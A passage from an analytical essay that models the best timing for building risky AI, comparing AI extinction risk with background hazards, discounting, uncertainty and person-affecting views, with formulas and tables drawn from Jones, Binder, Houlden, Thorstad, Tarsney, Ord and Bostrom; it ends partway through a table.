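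Now suppose the AI risk, δ = 1 − p, falls at a constant rate λ. Then p′ equals λδ, and the best date comes when λδ = h(1 − δ). Solving for δ gives the highest AI risk worth taking:

δ = h / (h + λ).

The table applies this formula to the reference hazards. It also shows how long humanity should wait if the AI risk starts at 10%.

| Background hazard per year | Highest risk, λ = 10% a year | Wait | Highest risk, λ = 1% a year | Wait |
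|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.001% | 91 years | 0.011% | 677 years |
| 1 in 14,000 | 0.07% | 49 years | 0.7% | 265 years |
| 0.091% (Ord without AI) | 0.9% | 24 years | 8.4% | 18 years |
| 0.1% (Stern) | 1.0% | 23 years | 9.1% | 10 years |
| 0.182% (one in six per century) | 1.8% | 17 years | 15.4% | none |

At the highest hazard and λ = 10%, building at once gives a 90% chance of a good outcome. Waiting 17 years raises it to 95%, even after allowing for the chance of extinction in the meantime.

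Waiting is better than building now if the background extinction hazard is below λδ/(1 − δ), where δ is the AI's current extinction risk and λ is the annual rate at which that risk falls. For an AI with a 10% risk and λ = 10%, this threshold is 1.1% a year, or 67% per century, so waiting is better under every published estimate of the background hazard. If λ is only 1%, the threshold falls to 0.11% a year. Waiting a little longer is then better at Stern's estimate of 0.1% a year, while building now is better at one in six per century. If safety does not improve at all, building immediately is better in the model at any AI risk short of certain extinction.

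### Why the acceptable risk is so much lower

In the once-only choice, a planner who did not discount the future accepted any risk below 100%, because the alternative was to live with the background hazard until it killed everyone. If AI can be delayed, the alternative is to live with that hazard for one more year, which carries at most a 0.18% chance of extinction across the range of published estimates. The planner has little reason to take a 50% risk from AI to avoid that if the AI will be noticeably safer next year.

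Discounting lowers the acceptable risk further. If people are already at the ceiling on utility, a planner who discounts at rate R and also counts the welfare of the years before AI should accept at most

h / (h + R + λ).

This formula follows from adding discounting to Binder's set-up, though he does not give it himself. With λ = 0, it reduces to h/(R + h), the cutoff for a one-time choice when growth brings no benefit. With R = 0.1% and a hazard of one in six per century, that cutoff is 65%. If the AI risk is falling by 10% a year, the cutoff falls to 1.8%.

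### The growth given up by waiting

A delay also postpones economic growth. In Jones's case with γ = 2, v = 6, R = 2% and 10% growth with AI, a successful AI built today would create a future worth 341.7 units. If the planner waits a year, discounting reduces that value by 2%, or 6.83 units. But people enjoy 6 units of ordinary welfare during the year, and 2% growth adds 0.17 units by giving the AI economy a better starting point. The net loss is 0.67 units, or about 0.2% of the value of the future.

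At this discount rate, postponing growth for a year loses slightly more value than a year's exposure to the highest background hazard. If we count both losses and again assume that the AI risk falls by 10% a year, an AI available now is worth building now only if its risk is below 1.6% at the lowest hazard or 3.1% at the highest. When the choice could be made only once, the cutoffs were 4.9% and 13.1%.

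For a planner with R = 0.1%, postponing growth by a year loses only 0.011% of the future, so the background hazard matters more and raises the acceptable risk from 0.11% to 1.9%. These figures leave out the people who would die of old age during the delay. Their deaths are central to a timing model that Bostrom published in 2026.

Houlden also finds that the loss from postponing growth can outweigh the gain in safety. He considers an AI that produces 30% growth and a 1% risk of extinction in each year that it runs. The planner can pause for six months before switching it on, which reduces the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. After the pause, the planner always runs the AI for longer because it is safer. But the pause increases welfare only if the curvature of utility is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. The pause's effect on the discounted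 value of the future ranges from a loss of around 0.4% to a gain of 3.27%.

A pause can do harm in this model because the planner can switch the AI off again. Under Jones's static rule with γ = 2, the planner would run an AI like this for about five years, at a total risk of 4.8%. Cutting the yearly risk by a tenth would therefore lower the total risk by less than half a percentage point.

Houlden also lets the planner choose the length of the pause, during which the yearly risk falls exponentially at 10% or 20% a year. In his original results, not pausing was best for most values of curvature and discounting. The best pauses in other cases included 5 and 13 years, which would cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6% and 0.27% respectively. In August 2025 he added a correction saying that his code had found local rather than global optima, so it had missed longer pauses that were better. With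 the corrected code, some pause is best in more cases. The original table should therefore not count as evidence that pauses are rarely worthwhile, but the correction does not affect the six-month results.

### Whether time makes AI safer

All these results depend on AI becoming safer during the delay. Houlden warns that a pause alone is unlikely to achieve this, and that people would also need to invest in safety research. In the formula, λ represents the progress researchers make on safety each year.

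In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could have learned little from the models of that time about the dangers of stronger systems. He says those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in significant ways. He thinks current models are much more informative. If he is right, λ was low in 2023 and is higher now, and a year of delay is worth more than it was then.

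In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He says the risk depends on how companies train their models and how societies govern them. This is a reasonable objection to Jones's fixed δ, but less so to a model in which δ can fall, although even there λ is an assumption rather than something people choose.

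Estimates of λ are little more than guesses. McAleese, whose report on AI timelines supplied the list of Ord's estimates, put the risk from a superintelligent AI built in 2022 at 50%. He guessed that each year of safety research would reduce it by about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take around 50 years. He expected diminishing returns, but thought a growing number of researchers and more relevant experiments would roughly offset them.

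The best time to build AI depends heavily on how its risk declines. If the risk falls by one percentage point every year, waiting remains worthwhile until it reaches zero, at any non-AI hazard in the range. With Ord's non-AI hazard, humanity would have about a 96% chance of surviving those 50 years. But getting from 2% to 1% may be much harder than getting from 50% to 49%. If the risk instead falls by 2% of its current level each year, the first year's progress is the same, but the best date to build, at the same hazard, is 122 years away. The AI risk is still 4.4% by then, and the overall chance of a good outcome is 86%.

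Progress could also come suddenly. Suppose the AI risk stays at 10% for 20 years and then a breakthrough cuts it to 1%. A planner who looked only one year ahead would see no progress and build at once, with a 90% chance of success. Waiting for the breakthrough would give a 95% chance, even if the risk of extinction from everything else were one in six per century. Binder notes that his condition has this limitation because it compares each date only with nearby dates.

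A delay could even make AI more dangerous. McAleese worries about a "hardware overhang", in which computers keep getting cheaper while nobody builds the AI. More groups could then afford to build it, including some too small to have a safety team, and competition between them could be harder to control. A delay that also slowed hardware progress would avoid some of this problem.

### What happens to the other dangers during the wait

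McAleese mainly argues that delaying AI reduces total existential risk if the AI risk falls by more than the other risks add up to in the meantime. He applies the distinction between state and step risks to Ord's estimates. The state risks, which include nuclear war, environmental damage, natural pandemics and asteroids, total about 0.003% a year. If a year of research removes one percentage point of AI risk, as he guesses, waiting removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. He concludes that humanity could wait 1,000 years without accumulating much state risk. At 0.003% a year, the total would be about 3%.

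However, most of the non-AI risk that Ord estimates comes from engineered pandemics and other future technologies, which McAleese also treats as step risks. His strongest reason for building AI sooner is that a safe AI could help humanity through these later transitions, whereas if AI came last, humanity would have to survive the others without its help and then face the risk from AI.

But building AI first would leave less time to make it safe, which could cancel the benefit. McAleese therefore favours slowing all dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, an approach Bostrom calls differential technological development. He thinks waiting centuries would be unwise, because other dangerous technologies would probably arrive in that time.

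A constant hazard of 0.091% a year doesn't reflect this difference between short and long delays. If the dangerous technologies are still decades away, a two-year delay now exposes humanity only to the state risks, or about 0.006%. If they arrive during the delay, the risk could be far higher than the constant hazard implies. If AI would speed up their arrival, for example by helping people design pathogens, delaying AI might delay them too.

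The state risks can also change during a delay, as nuclear and climate risk did between *The Precipice* and Ord's 2024 update. In his interview with Fitch, Ord suggested that ruling out war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of all existential risk this century. A delay might therefore lower the state risks if it rested on an agreement between rivals, or raise them if it worsened their relations.

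How much humanity loses by waiting also depends on whether AI would end the other dangers. For a planner who wants to maximise humanity's expected survival time, the highest AI risk worth taking halves if AI would only halve those dangers, falling from 1.8% to 0.9% at the highest hazard and λ = 10%. If AI would leave the other dangers unchanged, humanity would face them whether or not it waited, so they would be no reason to hurry.

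### When a government decides for itself

Binder points out that a government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. A nuclear war could destroy a country without killing everyone, so the government faces more risk from causes other than AI than humanity does, and it will accept more risk from AI. If it put its risk from other causes at 1% a year, and the AI risk were falling by 10% a year, it would build AI once the AI risk fell to 9.1%. If humanity's risk from other causes were 0.1% a year, the right level for humanity would be 1.0%.

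He adds that publishing a partial safety fix could therefore increase the danger. A fix that cut the AI risk from 12% to 8% might persuade this government to build at once, when humanity would do better to wait. But without the fix, the government would wait only about three years and then build at a risk of 9.1%, which is worse than building at once at 8%. The fix does harm only if something else, such as a treaty or a more careful developer, would have stopped the government from building at 9.1%.

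Competition adds another danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a rival builds an AI with a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that the rival's AI would also end the other dangers if it succeeded. For a cautious developer whose own AI risk is falling by 10% a year, the highest risk worth taking is then

(h + 0.10 × 0.20) / (h + 0.10 + 0.10).

This is 10.0% at the lowest background hazard and 10.8% at the highest. The rival affects the decision much more than all the non-AI dangers combined, so the low figures in the earlier table apply only if all the developers wait.

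### What the proposed delays would cost

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that slowing AI progress, without completely halting it, could greatly reduce the risk even if it gained only "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability. In November he suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly stronger model to improve its successors.

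That rule would delay the most powerful AI by more than 90 days, because it would slow each generation of models. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates, with wide uncertainty, that it would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day waiting period in Anthropic's experiment would delay such AI by about four weeks if companies kept to it throughout.

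Lifland, who works at the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. That would delay it by at most 14 years, and by less if nobody could have built it immediately.

The table shows the chance that humanity would die out from other causes during each delay, assuming a constant hazard.

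| Delay | 1 in 870,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year | 0.091% a year | 0.182% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 0.00005% | 0.003% | 0.04% | 0.08% |
| 1 year | 0.0001% | 0.007% | 0.09% | 0.18% |
| 2 years | 0.0002% | 0.014% | 0.18% | 0.36% |
| 14 years | 0.002% | 0.10% | 1.3% | 2.5% |

A delay of T years is worthwhile only if it reduces the AI risk by at least (1 − δ) × (e^(hT) − 1), where δ is the AI risk if it is built now. For small risks, this is almost the same as the figure in the table. If the AI risk is 10%, a two-year delay must lower it to 9.67% at the highest hazard, or 9.84% with Ord's non-AI estimates. At the lowest hazard, a reduction of 0.0002 percentage points is enough. A 14-year delay must lower the risk to 7.7% at the highest hazard.

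The two-year requirement is easy to meet if safety research makes any real difference. At λ = 10%, a two-year delay would reduce the AI risk from 10% to 8.2%, more than five times the reduction needed at the highest hazard. Adding Jones's growth and discounting barely changes the requirement in this example, because each year of delay loses about 0.2% of the future's value by postponing growth and gains about the same amount by postponing a 10% chance of extinction.

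The case for delay is weaker if AI is fairly safe. If the AI risk is 1%, a two-year delay at the highest background hazard would have to cut that risk by more than a third to be worthwhile, which requires λ above 20% a year. But if the superforecasters' 0.38% were the risk of building the AI now, a two-year delay at their much lower background hazard would only need to reduce it to about 0.36%.

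## Does it matter how long the danger lasts and how unsure we are of it?

Even if the risk of extinction over the next century is fixed at one in six, how long humanity can expect to last depends on how many later centuries are as dangerous. If all of them are, humanity can expect to last another 548 years. If only the next century is that dangerous, and the risk then falls to the natural rate of one in 870,000 a year, humanity has a five-in-six chance of a very long future and can expect to last about 725,000 years.

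Adding a background hazard to Jones's discount rate assumes that the first case holds and that the planner knows the hazard. These assumptions are harmless for a planner who discounts at 2% a year, but they can be badly wrong for one who hardly discounts at all.

### A lasting danger limits the value of the future

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* shows how much a permanent danger takes away. In its simplest model, which comes from Ord, every century of human life has the same value and carries the same extinction risk p. The whole future is then worth

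(1 − p) / p centuries.

At a risk of 20% per century, that is only four centuries. At 0.1% it is 999. (At one in six it is five centuries, a little less than 548 years, because the formula counts a century only if humanity survives to the end of it.)

Eliminating all of this century's risk would therefore be worth at most one extra century, because the next century would be just as dangerous. Building a risky AI instead adds to this century's risk. Each added percentage point reduces welfare by 5% of a century's worth if the usual risk is 20%, but by five centuries' worth if it is 0.2%. This is why a planner who doesn't discount the future tolerated more AI risk when the shared hazard was high.

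Thorstad uses the model to challenge the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, and he checks whether the claim holds under more generous assumptions. If the value of each century grows as the square of the number of centuries elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 49,950 times as much as the present century when the risk is 0.2%, but only 4.5 times as much when it is 20%. If value does not grow, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century is worth five-ninths as much as the present century.

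The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, extends the idea to any event that would wipe out the long-run effect of what people do now. Such events include later extinction and the evolution of another intelligent species that might replace humanity if humanity had died out. If these events happen at a constant rate, they reduce the expected effect of saving humanity today exactly as a discount rate would.

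Tarsney compares spending $1 million on reducing existential risk with spending it on public health, using deliberately cautious figures for how much the money could reduce the risk. If people eventually settle other stars, reducing existential risk is the better use only if the yearly rate of events that would later cancel its benefit is below about 0.0135%. If people stay on Earth, the rate must be below one in 80 million.

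The 0.0135% threshold lies between the non-AI hazards implied by the superforecasters' estimates (0.008%) and the specialists' (0.040%). But those groups were forecasting the years to 2100, while Tarsney's rate starts to apply a thousand years from now, a period for which nobody has a forecasting record.

### Could the danger pass without AI?

The usual reply is that humanity is living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils. On this view, technology has given people the power to destroy themselves before they have learned to control it, but the danger will fall to a very low level if they survive the next few centuries.

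Thorstad accepts that this would restore most of the value of the future, provided the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. He again considers cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1% per century, the cut is worth 16 centuries. (His text has 160, but his table gives that figure for a later risk of 0.01%.) The cut is worth 2.8 centuries if the danger lasts ten centuries, and 0.1 if it lasts fifty. He compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If that lasts a weekend, it is worth trying hard to survive. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

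He doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. If new technology made the world dangerous, more powerful technology could make it more dangerous. Tarsney adds that the risks people worry about most today were largely unimaginable a century ago, so new risks may replace them once they are solved. He still considers the time of perils plausible.

Thorstad examines three reasons for optimism. The first is that humanity may become wiser, which he finds too vague to support a large and rapid fall in risk. For example, a world government that cared about everyone would treat safety as less than seven times as important as a government caring only about the citizens of China or India would, since each country has more than 15% of the world's population. For a country with 5%, the factor would be only 20. The second reason is that richer societies may spend more on safety, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner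 argue. The third is that people may settle other planets. This would protect them from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks at only one in 10,000 per century. A colony on Mars would be a poor defence against an engineered disease that travellers could carry there, and the distances between stars would offer protection only after many millennia.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that a constant hazard is at least as hard to believe, because Stern's 0.1% a year would leave humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. That is a very confident prediction to draw from a rough allowance for catastrophe. Some dangers happen only once, and some feared technologies may turn out to be impossible, in which case they won't become more likely to kill anyone as time passes. The essay suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival.

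One candidate is AI itself, which Thorstad's paper mentions only in a footnote. A commenter on Harris's summary of the paper called this omission very unsatisfactory, saying that AI is the main reason most people believe the time of perils will end. Another replied that the idea of a friendly AI fixing everything forever was "severely unproven".

The omission matters less for the decision about AI. A planner comparing the futures with and without the AI needs to know whether the danger would end if nobody built it, and wisdom, wealth and space settlement are the main ways it could. If Thorstad is right that none of these is likely to work soon, the world without AI stays dangerous. He uses this scepticism to argue that reducing existential risk is less valuable than people think, but it would also be a reason to accept more risk from an AI that could end the danger.

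### One dangerous century or many

The table compares a danger that lasts one century with a permanent one, each with a one-in-six risk per century. In every case, a natural hazard of one in 870,000 a year remains after the dangerous century ends or an AI removes the danger. The other inputs are Jones's, with γ = 2 and growth of 2% without AI and 10% with it. The cutoffs, which neither Jones nor Thorstad calculates, come from splitting Jones's sum of future welfare at year 100 and using a different hazard for each part.

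| Danger | R = 2% | R = 0.1% | R = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, one century | 5.0% | 0.59% | 0.0007% |
| Shared, permanent | 5.0% | 1.4% | 0.94% |
| Removed by AI, one century | 12.2% | 16.4% | 16.7% |
| Removed by AI, permanent | 13.1% | 65% | 99.94% |

At R = 2%, how long the danger lasts makes almost no difference. The first hundred years carry 1 − e^(−2), or 86%, of the total weight this planner gives to the future, so what happens afterwards can't change the answer much.

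Without discounting, nearly all of the value comes after the first century. If that century is dangerous and AI doesn't change the danger, the chance of surviving it is five in six with or without AI. That factor cancels, so the planner tolerates no more AI risk than if the century had been safe. If AI removes the danger, it raises the chance of reaching the safe period from five in six to almost one, so the planner would accept a one-in-six risk of extinction from AI. If the danger would be permanent without AI, the planner would accept almost any AI risk, because there would otherwise be no safe period to reach.

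These results at R = 0 all follow approximately from one formula. Let q₀ be the probability that humanity reaches a long, safe future without AI, and q₁ the probability that it does so if the AI works. Then

δ* ≈ 1 − q₀/q₁.

Growth is missing because it adds little compared with hundreds of thousands of years of life. Suppose the dangerous century carries a one-in-six risk and the AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Building it is worthwhile only if q₁ is at least 0.833/0.9, or 92.6%. The AI would have to cut the century's other risks by more than half, from 16.7% to 7.4%.

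The tolerable risk depends only on the ratio between humanity's chance of lasting safety without AI and its chance with AI. If the chance is 5% without AI and 10% with it, the planner should accept a risk of extinction from AI of up to 50%. If AI leaves the chance at 5%, the planner should accept almost no risk, so even someone pessimistic about humanity's long-term safety can reject AI.

With Ord's estimates, the answer depends on how long the danger lasts. His non-AI risks come to 8.7% per century. If AI would end them and they would otherwise last forever, the cutoff is 9.2% at R = 2%, 48% at R = 0.1% and about 99.9% at R = 0. If they would last for only one century, the cutoff is 8.6%, 8.8% and 8.7% at the same three rates. Ord puts the risk from AI at 10%, so in the one-century case a planner should refuse at all three.

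At R = 0, the advice changes if the danger lasts longer than about 115 years, because a risk of 0.091% a year then adds up to more than 10%. Ord expects the risk to fall once humanity gets through the present period, but nobody can say to within a few decades when that will be. He also warns that each of his estimates could be wrong by a factor of 3, and an error of that size would be enough to change the advice.

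The cutoff rises much faster with the length of the danger if AI would remove the danger than if both futures share it. If the danger is one in six per century and R = 0, the cutoff is 31% for a removable danger that lasts two centuries and 52% for one that lasts four. A shared danger would have to last about 4,000 years to raise the cutoff halfway to 0.94%, which is the cutoff when the shared danger is permanent.

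An AI must also remove the danger rather than postpone it. A reader's comment on *The discount rate is not zero*, a forum post about valuing the long-term future, gives an extreme example. If humanity would go extinct a second later anyway, preventing an extinction would give a population of 10 billion only about 317 more years of life in total. If an AI merely delayed the dangerous century by a hundred years, the cutoff at R = 0 would be 0.003% instead of 16.7%. An AI that enforced nuclear disarmament for three generations and then lost control of it might achieve only this kind of delay.

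### When the planner does not know the hazard

Published estimates of the background hazard differ so widely that a planner can hardly be sure of any one of them. Suppose the planner thinks the permanent hazard is equally likely to be one in 870,000 a year (the safe world) or one in six per century (the dangerous world). The simplest approach would be to put the average of the two hazards, 0.091% a year, into Jones's formula. That average happens to equal Ord's non-AI estimate, and it gives a cutoff of 0.49% for a shared hazard with R = 0 and γ = 2.

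That is about 400 times too high. The planner should work out the welfare of each world separately and then average the totals:

- In the safe world, U is 6,089,950 without AI and 6,089,990 with it.
- In the dangerous world, U is 3,794 without AI and 3,830 with it.
- The averages are 3,046,872 and 3,046,910.
- The cutoff is δ* = 38/3,046,910, or 0.001%.

The mistake comes from averaging rates when the planner cares about lengths of time. The average hazard, 0.091% a year, implies an expected future of about 1,100 years. But a planner with an even chance of being in a world that lasts 870,000 years or one that lasts 548 years can expect about 435,000 years. Averaging the two worlds' cutoffs also gives the wrong answer, 0.47%.

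If a successful AI would reduce the hazard to the lower value, the correct cutoff is 50%. Survival in the dangerous world depends almost entirely on AI, while AI has no effect on survival in the safe one, so the planner should accept an AI risk up to the probability of being in the dangerous world. Putting the average hazard into the formula would instead give a cutoff of 99.9%.

| Case | Correct cutoff | Cutoff from the average hazard |
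|---|---|---|
| Shared, R = 0 | 0.001% | 0.49% |
| Removed by AI, R = 0 | 50% | 99.9% |
| Shared, R = 2% | 4.95% | 4.95% |
| Removed by AI, R = 2% | 9.0% | 9.2% |

At R = 0, using the average makes the planner far too willing to build the AI in both cases, but at R = 2% it is good enough.

### Why the lowest hazard counts most

Economists found the same effect in discount rates. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, considers a planner who doesn't know which interest rate will apply in future centuries. The planner should average the discount factors (the value today of a dollar received in a given future year) rather than the rates. Over a long period, the factors for higher rates shrink to almost nothing, so the average depends almost entirely on the lowest possible rate, and the effective rate falls towards it. The UK and France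 already use declining discount rates, as Freeman, Groom and Pizer note.

When the risk is extinction, survival probabilities take the place of discount factors. If humanity is still alive in a thousand years, it was probably in the safe world all along. Tarsney makes this point in a footnote, and the table shows how it applies to the example above.

| Years from now | Chance of being in the safe world, if humanity has survived | Effective hazard per year |
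|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.091% |
| 500 | 71% | 0.052% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 0.025% |
| 5,000 | 99.99% | 0.00014% |

Averaging is easier to justify here than with interest rates, where economists have argued over whether to average the present or future value of money. The chance of surviving to a given date is the average of the chances in the two worlds, weighted by how likely each world is.

Ord reaches a similar conclusion in an appendix to *The Precipice*. He sets time preference to zero and discounts only for the "catastrophe rate", as *The discount rate is not zero* explains. This rate is the combined risk from natural and man-made causes, and it can change over time. Since it is uncertain, he says, people should discount the distant future as if they lived in the safest world they find plausible.

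Planning as if the world were safe suits a shared hazard, where the correct cutoff of 0.001% is close to the safe world's 0.0007%. It would be a mistake when AI might remove the danger. A safe world has almost no danger to remove, so a planner making that assumption would tolerate practically no AI risk, even though the correct cutoff is 50%.

The effect is weaker when the possible hazards are closer together. *Extinction risk and longtermism* says that someone who finds Stern's 0.1% a year and Ng's 0.01% equally credible should end up much closer to Ng. For a shared hazard with R = 0, the cutoff is 0.54% with Stern's figure and 0.06% with Ng's. If each figure has an even chance of being right, the cutoff is 0.10%, compared with 0.30% if the two hazards are averaged first.

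With log utility, the lowest hazard also dominates, but here it raises the cutoff. A planner with R = 0 who is unsure whether the world is safe or dangerous would accept an 80% risk, the same as if the world were known to be safe.

### Small probabilities and large futures

A planner who does not discount may therefore base the decision on a world that probably doesn't exist. Suppose the planner is 99% sure of being in the dangerous world and the hazard is shared. The remaining 1% chance of being in the safe world lowers the cutoff from 0.94% to 0.056%, because the safe world lasts so long that even this small chance makes up most of the expected future. A lower hazard in the safe world would reduce the cutoff further, and the evidence allows hazards below one in 870,000 a year.

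Tarsney finds the same sensitivity when he compares spending on existential risk with spending on public health. He assigns a one-in-a-thousand chance to large-scale space settlement and, if that happens, a one-in-a-thousand chance that nullifying events occur at a rate of no more than one in a million a year. These small chances are enough to make spending on existential risk worth at least 47 times as much. He worries that this is a form of fanaticism, in which minuscule probabilities of enormous benefits override everything else. People who share that worry have a reason to discount the future a little or to ignore very small probabilities, and either would bring the tolerable risk from AI back up.

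The problem is milder when AI would remove the danger. The highest AI risk worth accepting is then about 1% if the planner sees a 1% chance of being in the dangerous world, and about 99% if the planner sees a 99% chance. This cutoff changes in proportion to the probability of the dangerous world, so a remote possibility has only a small effect on it.

In that case, finding out which world is real would also be valuable. Suppose the two worlds are equally likely and the AI has a 10% risk of causing extinction. Building it at once preserves 90% of the value of a safe future. If the planner could learn the truth first and build only in the dangerous world, that would rise to 95%. At R = 0, the answer would be worth waiting 64 years for, even allowing for the chance of extinction in the meantime. But surviving those years would reveal little, since humanity would probably survive them in either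 world. The planner would need direct evidence about the dangers, such as whether anyone could make a pathogen capable of killing everybody.

### When the average hazard is the right one

Weitzman's result requires low rates to persist, which for extinction means that a safe world must stay safe. Weitzman says that if low rates last for a long time but not forever, the result holds for the coming centuries but eventually fails.

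Suppose instead that the hazard keeps switching between one in 870,000 a year and one in six per century, spending an average of 1,000 years at each level. No world is permanently safe, and humanity can expect to last only about 1,600 years, even though the starting odds are the same as before. With R = 0 and a shared hazard, the cutoff is 0.34%, which is much closer to the 0.49% given by the average hazard than to the 0.001% for worlds where the hazard never changes. If the hazard switched every few decades, using the average would give almost exactly the right cutoff.

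Economists can look for persistence in interest rates using historical data. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) uses two centuries of American rates to estimate how much uncertainty should lower the long-run discount rate. There is no comparable record for man-made extinction risks, so a planner who does not discount must judge how long periods of safety last as well as how safe the world is now. On these figures, the judgement about how long safety lasts can change the tolerable risk by a factor of more than 200.

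## Does the other danger matter if only people alive today count?

A planner who cares only about people alive today has much less reason to worry about extinction from other causes, because nearly all of those people will die within a century anyway. Even if the risk of extinction from other causes were one in six per century, someone who expects to live another 40 years would lose fewer than three of those years on average.

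Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what a planner should do if only the interests of people alive today count. Philosophers call this view person-affecting, and it gives no weight to whether future generations come into existence. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The condition is ordinary mortality, and about 170,000 people die each day.

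### The rule for people alive today

Suppose everyone faces a constant yearly risk of death m, so that they can expect to live another 1/m years. If each year has quality q, their remaining life is worth q/m. Let m₀ and q₀ be the values without AI, and m₁ and q₁ the values if AI succeeds. An AI with probability x of killing everyone at once makes people better off on average if

(1 − x) × q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀,

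which gives Bostrom's rule:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, so m₀ is 2.5% a year. If AI could hold everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, people could expect to live another 1,400 years. If the quality of life didn't change, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%.

If AI instead extended the remaining 40 years to only 60, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. If AI also made life twice as good, the two cutoffs would rise to 98.6% and 66.7%.

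### Adding the other dangers

Bostrom's 40 years comes from ordinary life expectancy, which does not allow for human extinction. To include it, add the background hazard h to m₀, and also to m₁ if the hazard would continue after AI succeeds. The following cutoffs are not in his paper but follow from his rule. At one in six per century, h is 0.182% a year:

- If AI ends the hazard, the cutoff is 1 − 0.071/2.682, or 97.3%.
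- If the hazard persists, the cutoff is 1 − 0.254/2.682, or 90.5%.

Ending the hazard adds only 0.2 percentage points because a person is much more likely to die from ordinary causes than from extinction. Without AI, extinction accounts for 7% of a person's total yearly risk of dying.

A hazard that persists matters more because AI has removed most other causes of death. It would then account for 72% of the total risk and cut life expectancy from 1,400 years to 394.

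Like longer lives in Jones's model, this lowers the tolerable risk, but rarely by enough to change a decision. For an AI with a 95% chance of killing everyone, the advice changes from "build" to "do not build" when the persistent hazard exceeds 0.056% a year, or 5.5% a century. For an AI with a 10% chance, the hazard would have to exceed 22% a year.

The next table shows how the cutoff changes under other assumptions, using a hazard of one in six per century. The last row uses Bostrom's middle estimate of how quickly extra years of life lose value.

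| Life expectancy if AI succeeds | No hazard | AI ends the hazard | Hazard persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 97.3% | 90.5% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 37.9% | 31.1% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% | 44.2% | 45.9% | 42.7% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3%, with extra years worth less | 35.0% | 36.6% | 33.8% |

Discounting at 3% a year more than halves the tolerable risk, because most of the 1,400 years are too far away to count for much. Discounting also makes a persistent hazard less important, since the hazard mainly threatens those distant years.

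If AI improved the quality of life without changing ordinary mortality, a persistent hazard would not affect the tolerable risk from AI, because it would shorten life equally with and without AI. The cutoff would depend only on how much the quality of life improved. Doubling it would justify a risk of up to 50%, however large the hazard.

### What safety alone is worth to people alive today

If AI ended every other extinction risk but left people's lives otherwise unchanged, the cutoff would be h/(m₀ + h). That is 6.8% if the other risks total one in six per century, and 3.5% with Ord's non-AI estimates. The cutoff is this low because people alive today would gain only the few years of life they would otherwise expect to lose to extinction. A planner who counted future generations equally and did not discount the future would accept any risk below 100% for the same benefit.

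They would accept a 10% AI risk for this benefit alone only if the background hazard were at least 0.28% a year, or 24% per century, which is higher than any of the reference values. The very high cutoffs in Bostrom's model therefore come from curing ageing and disease, and hardly at all from protecting humanity against other catastrophes.

Younger people have more to gain from that protection. If the hazard is one in six per century, ending it would justify a 9.9% risk from AI for someone with 60 years left but only 1.4% for someone with eight. Extending lives has the opposite effect. If AI gave both people another 20 years, the younger one should accept a risk of up to 25% and the older one up to 71%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable.

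However, the extinction hazard may understate the danger for this planner, because it leaves out disasters that humanity would survive. A war that killed a tenth of the population would be a tenth as bad as extinction for the people alive at the time, even if humanity later recovered. A 1% yearly chance of such a war would therefore add 0.1 percentage points to everyone's yearly mortality, as much as Stern's allowance for extinction. A planner concerned with humanity's long-term survival might almost ignore the same war. The background hazard for existing people could thus be well above the published extinction estimates, though it would have to be many times higher to match the 2.5% from ordinary causes.

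### How long should people wait?

Bostrom also lets the planner delay AI while it becomes safer. In the simplest version, the AI risk falls at a constant rate λ and the planner should launch once it reaches

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ).

With his mortality figures and λ = 10% a year, the tolerable risk is 19.4%. Binder's timing rule, whose only goal is humanity's survival, gave 1.8% at the highest background hazard. Existing people should accept a much higher risk because about one in 40 of them dies during each year of waiting.

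Adding a one-in-six risk per century of extinction from other causes raises the tolerable risk of extinction from AI from 19.4% to 20.6% if AI would end that other risk, and lowers it to 19.1% if the other risk would persist. If the AI risk starts at 50%, the best delay shortens from 9.5 years to 8.9 in the first case and lengthens to 9.6 in the second.

In his fuller model, Bostrom assumes that researchers make AI safer fastest just after a complete system becomes available, when they can study it directly. In one scenario, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. He therefore favours building the AI quickly and then pausing briefly before using it widely.

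*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then tests what happens if ordinary mortality changes during the pause. The table gives the paper's best delays for a scenario in which the AI is available immediately, life is twice as good after AI as before, and extra years of life gradually lose value.

| AI risk at the start | Mortality stays at 1 in 40, 3% discounting | Falls to 1 in 1,400, 3% discounting | Falls to 1 in 1,400, 1.5% discounting | Rises to 1 in 20, 3% discounting |
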